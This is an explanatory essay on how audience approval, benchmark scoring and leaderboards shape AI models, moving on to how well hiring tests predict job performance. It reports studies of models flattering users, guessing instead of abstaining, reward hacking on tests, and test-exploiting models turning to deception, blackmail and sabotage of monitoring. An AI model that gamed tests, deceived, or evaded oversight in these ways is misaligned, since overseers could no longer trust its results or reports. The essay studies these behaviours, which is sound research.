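In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found instead that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. Their 1,500 participants made decisions on matters such as investing and sharing money, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and others after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

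These results are compatible if people like some flattery, especially about their personal lives, but dislike too much of it. Selection by users would then push models towards a preferred level of flattery and keep them near it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models. All favoured the user's side, but this bias showed no significant upward trend after 2024. That would be expected if models had already reached the preferred level, though companies' efforts to reduce flattery could produce the same pattern.

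### Choosing among finished models

El and Zou, and separately Williams and colleagues, adjusted model weights directly on audience approval (the inner loop). By contrast, a developer who only chooses among finished variants can't create a behaviour that none of them has.

In El and Zou's experiment, 1.66% of Qwen's posts contained an invented number before training, and 4.79% did after text feedback. Choosing between two posts could at most double the original share, to about 3.3%, even if the audience had always picked the post with the invented number. Training therefore probably did more than copy the audience's choices, though the counts are small enough that chance could explain the excess. Some of the increase might also come from the extra training itself. Training another copy of Qwen on randomly chosen posts would show how much.

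The same data allow a rough test of the outer loop. El and Zou trained each model in two ways for each task. Suppose a developer kept whichever version beat the original by a larger margin. Across both audiences, there was no clear trend, as the kept version had a higher rate of flagged content than the other in 11 of 20 comparisons, a lower rate in seven and the same rate in two. The kept version's rate was lower in all four comparisons of sales pitches but higher in seven of the eight for social media posts.

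Every trained version of Qwen and Llama beat its original, so a developer choosing by win rate would always have replaced the original with a model trained on approval. Flagged content usually rose with that training. In this experiment, whether the developer trained on approval at all mattered more than which of the two trained versions they kept.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of selecting among a model's answers without training the model. They used 360 prompts designed to invite answers that, for example, make a moral judgement on the user's behalf. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not lower the share of such judgement-making and similar answers, or substantially raise it. Users' own ratings seem to favour these answers more than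 the reward model does, so the effect of selection depends on who or what does the scoring.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) is the experiment closest to the natural selection that Hendrycks describes. An AI model rewrote the instructions given to trading agents, and the market determined which agents survived. The instructions evolved towards undesirable behaviour, although the researchers set no objective and the agents had no information that they were under selection. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents revised their own strategies as they competed in 50 scenarios, and drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could work. Both experiments changed instructions or strategies, which a developer can replace far more easily than a disposition stored in a model's weights.

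Finished models can differ in sycophancy, so selection among them would have some variation to act on. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the model families it measured were sycophantic before post-training, and that later stages could increase or reduce it. For Tülu 3, a 70-billion-weight model, 90% of the questions on which the model gave in most to user pressure before the final training stage were also among those on which the final model gave in most. For a sibling built from the same base model, the figure was only 50%, so siblings can differ in when they give in.

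Models also differ in how often they mislead. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), competing AI agents sent 2,583 emails, and 12.6% of them were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, although the experiment wasn't designed to provoke this. A model's capability didn't predict how often it misled others, so choosing more capable models would not by itself have made the emails more honest.

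It is also uncertain how long such changes in behaviour last. El and Zou tested their models only on the kind of writing they had trained them for. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful behaviour often spread from one setting to another, which is better evidence of a disposition. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of models that became misaligned after narrow training, found that small details of the training data had large effects. A few good examples seemed to correct the models, mostly because of a difference in answer length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly train the models into and out of misalignment. A developer's later training might likewise remove or restore a habit learned from an audience.

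No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the outer loop directly. To do so, researchers would need to build several models without training them on audience approval, let an audience choose one, and compare its honesty with that of a randomly chosen model. The effect might be hard to detect. Suppose 27 variants mislead in 2% of messages on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that this rate correlates with audience approval at 0.3. By the earlier formula, choosing the winner would raise the rate by about 0.3 points. Distinguishing 2.3% from 2% would take roughly 19,000 messages from each of the two models, compared with the 1,024 per task in El and Zou's tests.

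## How grading rules teach models to guess and to exploit tests

El and Zou's simulated audiences could reward invented facts because they had no way to check them. A benchmark with an answer key can check every answer, but the usual scoring still favours a model that makes up an answer over one that answers "I don't know".

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing then always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even when the guess is a stranger's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an AI model rates answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't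 know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

Confident falsehoods of this kind, known as hallucinations, begin in pretraining. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a model can learn, so it can't work out one it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if its training data contain no mistakes. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

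Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 0.5, three points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as two) and nine at 0.9.

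For example, suppose two models take a 100-question test and can both answer the same 60 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets 20% of them right, which adds 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

| Scoring rule | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 68 |
| t = 0.5, penalty of 1 | 60 | 36 |
| t = 0.75, penalty of 3 | 60 | −28 |

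A developer choosing between these models by the usual score would keep the one that guesses, even though it knows no more. Any penalty above a quarter of a point would reverse the choice.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model is two points higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 against the newer model's −4. OpenAI released the newer model anyway, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't always stop a developer from choosing a more careful model.

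### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested this on SimpleQA with four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

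Under the ordinary grading rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the grading rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. When the penalty was zero, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

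Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything. A new scoring rule can expose overconfidence immediately, but developers still have to reduce it through training or model selection.

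Critics, including The Algorithmic Bridge in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, say the paper's idea is old. Kalai and colleagues agree that error penalties are old, and note that India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the SAT have used them. They add the proposal to state the penalty openly and to change the main benchmarks instead of creating another test for hallucination.

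Benchmarks are only one source of this pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their choices will tend to favour confidence. Correcting every benchmark would leave that bias in place. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores count against a safeguard, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected a safeguard for that reason.

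Kalai and colleagues accept that the method is artificial in some ways. Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A grader with only three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", also gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "probably in autumn".

### Benchmarks that subtract points for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, scores a wrong answer below an abstention and cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for doing so. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

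When the company launched version 4 of its overall index, Gemini 3 Pro led this benchmark with a score of just 13, according to VentureBeat. It had the highest accuracy, at 54%, but its hallucination rate was 88%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 11 points lower, but its score was only three points lower because it abstained more often.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the top score was 54 by late 2026. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. The penalty for wrong answers put it eight points behind Gemini.

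Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Google's models had gone from hallucinating more than their main rivals to hallucinating least. We would expect this if Google had responded to the penalty, but it may have had other reasons to reduce errors. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, so the early and late figures aren't directly comparable. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions.

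A penalty also has less effect if it counts for little in a combined index. In version 4 of the index, accuracy and hallucination rate on this benchmark each counted for 6.25%. In the current version, accuracy counts for 10% and hallucination rate for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The careful model in the earlier example abstains on 40 questions. If it guesses at one of them, a right answer adds one point to its accuracy, while a wrong answer adds 2.5 points to its hallucination rate. Under the old weights, the guess would raise the model's index score on average only if the model were more than 71% sure. Under the new weights, that threshold falls to 56%.

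Harvey LAB-AA, the company's version of a legal benchmark, is stricter. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

### Full marks without doing the task

Penalising wrong answers works only if the grader can tell which answers are wrong. Tests of AI agents often use a program to check whether the agent has completed a task, and sometimes an agent can pass the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designer did not intend.

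In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, published rates of reward hacking for several versions of a prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints them. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. If METR made 20 attempts with each prompt, as the round figures suggest, these differences could easily be chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

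*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in every attempt at certain tasks where the model could see how the program calculated its score. This result does not measure how often models cheat in general.

Newer models also exploit tests. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do this more often. Rogero cites two comparisons that found they generally do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

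Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight influential agent benchmarks. As Buntz reports, it scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It scored about 98% and 73% on the other two. These flaws let an agent score highly without doing the work, whereas most of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct work. A high score on these benchmarks therefore isn't enough to show that a model did the tasks. The result doesn't mean that the scores companies publish are false, because the researchers built this agent specifically to exploit the tests.

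An exploit can also determine which variant a developer keeps. Suppose 26 variants score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of them will score about 66%. A 27th variant of average ability finds an exploit that works on a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail, so it scores 70% and the developer keeps it. Testing more variants would only slowly raise the best score achieved without an exploit, and any of the added variants might also exploit the test.

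Making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but Rogero notes that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers block the easy ones. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems while cheating on a security benchmark, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month.

### Whether exploiting tests leads to other misconduct

A model that learns to fool tests might become less trustworthy in general. In November 2025, Anthropic studied this by giving models hints about how to fool the tests on coding tasks, then training them on those tasks with reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, the models that learned to fool the tests also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

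The most successful remedy Anthropic tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit them, but the habit doesn't spread to other kinds of misconduct, possibly because the model is following instructions and so doesn't learn to break rules. Rogero says nobody fully understands why it works.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open Llama model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail but an exploit would pass. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

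They then measured misconduct in three ways. First, an AI auditor tested the models in 101 scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. In the second test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In the third, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of the AI. The researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

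By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. Their misconduct scores rose as they learned, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the models never learned to exploit the tests. Models trained with an inoculation prompt had about the same misconduct scores as models that never learned to exploit the tests.

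Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. A developer who looked only at the model's answers about reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that the documents had worked.

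The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit. A separate study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that an effective prompt may be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Both experiments gave the models hints about how to cheat, and Jose and Stastny's experiment made honest success impossible, so neither shows how often ordinary training has this effect. The blackmail and framing scenarios are also artificial. But *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used a small, open test environment, likewise found that reward hacking carried over to new domains.

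The inner loop produced the misconduct in these experiments, but the outer loop could preserve it. On Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests, models that exploited the errors scored higher than models that wrote correct programs. A developer who kept the top scorer would therefore have kept a model more prone to blackmail and deception, even without testing for either.

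## Whether competition changes the models or only the reported scores

A company can rise in a ranking by changing its model or by changing what it publishes about the model. GPT-4o's flattery was a change in the model itself and reached hundreds of millions of people, but some of the effort companies put into ranking higher may never affect the product.

The argument that competition mainly changes reporting is that training a better model is slow and may fail, while a company can improve its reported results without changing its product. It can choose which benchmarks to show, run the tests in a way that suits its model, or enter a version made for the leaderboard. It also has a reason not to tune the product itself for leaderboards, because some customers would dislike the result. If this is right, competition produces misleading charts about ordinary models, and independent testing would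 undo most of the damage.

The opposing view is that competition changes the models themselves, because developers use the same measurements to help choose data, rewards and checkpoints, and training spreads the effects beyond the test. In one experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data encouraging good traits to a broader reinforcement-learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, even in domains the added data didn't cover, and it was harder to steer towards harm. If good traits spread this way, flattery and guessing probably can too. Later models may then learn these habits from the earlier model's answers. Independent testing could reveal the habits, but to fix them developers would have to change what they reward.

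Both accounts can be true of the same company, or even of two versions of the same model.

### Which scores companies publish

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied how 11 leading developers presented their models during 2025. They read the main announcement for each of 139 releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned, 231 in all. They left out technical papers and model cards (documents that describe a model in more detail) because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the public.

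Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one company, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. A buyer comparing two new models would often find few benchmarks with scores for both.

Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, so any pressure these announcements create favours capability.

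Evidence that a test is faulty seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the estimate.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as flexible tools for telling a story of progress. Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove that companies hide bad results, because outsiders don't know which scores a company measured but didn't report. Companies also report different benchmarks partly because their models do different things. The sample included models that generate images, audio or video, and coding benchmarks don't apply to speech models.

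Selective reporting could mislead people a good deal even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and their scores on 20 benchmarks differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each model will win about ten. If each company shows only the benchmarks its model wins, each chart will show that company's model ahead on every benchmark, by an average of 3.2 points.

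### How the set-up changes a score

A score also depends on how the tester runs the test. An AI agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both changes are larger than the amount the record score rose in the six months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. A company that runs its own model in a favourable scaffold and a rival's in an ordinary one could therefore report a large lead even if the models are equally good.

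Simple question-and-answer tests leave less room for this. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than chance would produce on so short a test. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers publish for this benchmark match independent runs, which is evidence against routine exaggeration, at least where outsiders can easily check.

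Rewording the questions can change scores far more than changing the instructions around them. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found an average gap of 74.7 points between the highest and lowest accuracy under different valid phrasings of the same problems. Replacing one ordinary phrasing with another would usually change a score much less.

The program that reads a model's answers can also affect its reported score. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

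Mistakes in how a benchmark is run can raise or lower scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion weights that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment included each project's later history, so the model could look up the fixes. Independent testers more often face errors that lower a score. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, through 15 companies that host it, and its score on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to below 40%. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers. An independent score well below the developer's own therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer exaggerated.

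### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena and released a different one for download. Meta's launch announcement of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an arena score of 1417, enough for second place, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version".

According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people soon found that the model behaved very differently outside the arena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. Interconnects called the arena results fake and criticised Meta for not releasing the model that produced them.

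The arena's organisers responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. In the statement Willison quotes, the organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They promised to change their rules and to test the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

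Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the freely available model. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

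Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. He attributed the mixed quality users reported to hosting services that were still setting up the new model. This is plausible as a partial explanation, since Epoch AI found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. But hosting problems can't explain the gap on the arena, where the two versions were different models.

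Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the arena, and that the released version, which by then stood at 35th, had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). If so, the practice went beyond the arena. But LeCun also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

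The fall from second to 32nd probably overstates the difference in quality, because models on the arena are often very few points apart. Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of the fall, since the experimental version dropped only to fifth when the arena adjusted for them. Its tone may have won the remaining votes, or its answers may have been better in ways that voters valued. The released version did reasonably well on fixed tests, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's index at the time of its release.

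If Zuckerberg is right that the released model had no arena tuning, competition changed its reported score and little else. Competition did change the behaviour of the submitted model, because Meta's staff made it write in a style that voters liked. Users would have received the long answers and emoticons too if Meta had chosen to release that version.

That choice may not have fully protected Meta's products. Zuckerberg also told Patel that optimising too much for benchmarks like the arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most usage. He said Meta would rely mainly on how people use and rate its own products, which would replace pressure from arena voters with pressure from users.

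The episode also shows that presenting results misleadingly can harm a developer. LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. When Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the manipulated results and made its praise conditional on independent tests.

### Four tests that separate the two explanations

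The simplest check is whether the company released the same weights that it tested. If it didn't, the score is poor evidence about the product. Singh and colleagues warned in 2025 that the arena did not guarantee a match, though Arena has since tightened its rules. Even identical weights may perform differently in a product, because benchmarks normally run through an API, the connection that programmers use, whereas a chatbot may add its own instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

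A change in a model's dispositions should also appear in situations that nobody tested. Gains from optimising for a coding benchmark often don't carry over in this way. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined public models optimised for SWE-bench. These models beat their base models by a wide margin on SWE-bench but generally did no better on two other sets of programming tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned models in six settings. All six improved on the kind of task they were trained on, but across three other benchmarks, scores rose in five cases and fell in 13. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten, so it is uncertain whether the training did harm, but there is no sign of a general gain.

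*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested speech recognition models on recordings that disagree with a benchmark's official transcript, and on recordings in which spoken numbers had been masked. Many of the top scorers on two public benchmarks reproduced the official transcript anyway, far more often than chance would allow. So competitive pressure had changed the models themselves, not only their reported scores. But adding other audio to a recording could switch the behaviour on or off. The models seem able to transcribe the audio accurately, but to stop doing so when a recording resembles the benchmark, so the behaviour may hardly affect ordinary users even though it is stored in the weights.

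If optimisation causes a trait, more optimisation should usually produce more of it. In the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, the win rate on ArenaHard rose with each increase in arena data. Nobody has published similar measurements at increasing levels of selection among finished variants. Meta's 27 private variants could provide them, but outsiders would need to see the answers from all 27, including the variants Meta rejected.

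The last check is whether the trait survives into later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that did. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

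The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers. But as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI then found many of these mentions in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

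OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The reward was unrelated to any leaderboard, but a habit that wins arena votes could spread the same way if a developer reuses the winning model's answers as training data.

The table applies the four checks to Maverick and to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Same weights scored and released? | Appears in untested settings? | Grows with optimisation? | Persists into later models? |
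|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick's arena style | No | Unknown, since Meta kept the scored version | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Apparently | Yes; it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts | Unknown | Weaker in GPT-5, after deliberate work |
| Training on arena data | Experiment only | No gain in general knowledge; style not tested elsewhere | Yes | Not tested |
| Guessing instead of abstaining | Rarely verified | Yes; models also invent facts in ordinary use | Unknown | Weaker in some newer models |
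| Exploiting coding tests | Experiment only | Yes, including blackmail scenarios | Yes; misconduct rose as exploiting did | Not tested |

GPT-4o is the strongest case of user pressure affecting a released model. Benchmarks are not the only reason models guess. A trait clearly grew with optimisation in two cases, both of them experiments that trained the models directly.

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence by running the same behavioural tests on every variant they consider and publishing all the results, including those for the variants they reject. If the chosen variants repeatedly flattered users or guessed more than the rejected ones, selection between variants would be favouring those traits. Repeating the tests on the next generation of models would show whether the traits lasted.

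## How strongly credentials and performance reviews select people

Outsiders rarely see the model variants that developers reject, but the evidence on how employers choose people is much better. Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's scores on hiring tests with how well they do their jobs. Economists and education researchers have studied how people behave when their pay, or their school's future, depends on a measure.

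### How well hiring methods predict performance

The predictive validity of a hiring method is the correlation between scores on it and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A method with a validity of 0 is no better than a lottery, while one with a validity of 1 would rank applicants perfectly.

For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter, who put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2021, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many such figures were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

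They traced the problem to a correction for range restriction. Researchers can observe job performance only among people an employer hired. If the employer hired the top scorers on a test, their scores will be close together, so the test will seem to predict less than it would among all applicants. Height would likewise seem to matter little in basketball if you looked only at professional players. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the spread of scores has shrunk. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score cuts the standard deviation by 40%, so the correction raises the observed correlation by about two-thirds.

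But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores. If the original hiring method and the new test correlate at 0.5 or less, the spread of scores shrinks by no more than about 10% unless the employer was extremely selective. Earlier summaries applied the large correction to these studies too.

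The table gives the old estimates and the revised ones from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts each revised estimate into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants will perform better, assuming normal distributions.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
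|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The revised list has no figure for education, which Schmidt and Hunter put at 0.10, or a 53% chance. Their estimate may understate the value of a required degree, because people without the degree never get the job and so never enter the data. A required credential can also exclude many people without predicting much about how well the rest will work.

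An employer who picks the top scorer of ten applicants in a structured interview can expect, by the best-of-N formula, someone 0.65 standard deviations better at the job than the average applicant. Picking by education would give a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, and picking by a test that predicted job performance perfectly would give 1.54.

Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six, and 0.56 if the employer leaves out the ability test. The validity of a single method also varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings.

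Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, deny that ability tests are much less valid than earlier work reported. Other critics object that a lack of data about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite a 1984 review of ability tests in which the observed correlation was 0.34 among existing employees but 0.26 where employers had used the test to hire, as one would expect if restriction were greater in the second group. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, identify the use of national norms, instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants, as another source of overestimation.

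Newer data also give a low figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Sackett is one of its authors, so it isn't independent support. But the 0.16 doesn't depend on the disputed correction, and it would have to more than triple to reach 0.51. Jobs may also have changed, since fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams. Ability tests remain very good at predicting how well people learn in training.

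### How often supervisors disagree

Once someone has the job, a supervisor's review helps determine pay and promotion. Its precision depends on interrater reliability, the correlation between the ratings two supervisors give the same employees.

The usual estimate of the interrater reliability of supervisors' performance ratings was long 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts it at 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. But Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, found that it was 0.61 when researchers collected the ratings for a study and only 0.45 when employers collected them for administrative decisions, such as promotions. Supervisors tend to be more lenient in real reviews, perhaps because they also want to motivate people and stay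 on good terms with them.

Suppose two supervisors each name the best tenth of a large staff. About 29% of the first supervisor's choices would also be on the second's list if the reliability were 0.45, and about 43% if it were 0.65.

Even so, a review is more precise than a hiring test. One supervisor's rating correlates with the average view of many supervisors at the square root of the reliability, which is 0.67 for a reliability of 0.45. Promoting the top-rated of ten employees would then gain about 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for hiring by interview. This generously assumes that the supervisors' shared view is true performance. They may all overrate confident people, for example, and Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors' ratings may be a deficient measure of performance.

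Averaging two independent supervisors' ratings would raise reliability from 0.45 to 0.62. Asking the same supervisor again helps much less, because one supervisor's ratings are already quite consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.81. Most of the error therefore lies in that supervisor's particular view of the employee. Someone whom a supervisor underrates this year can expect a similar rating from them next year, but may do better under a different supervisor.

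### Why weak incentives can be best

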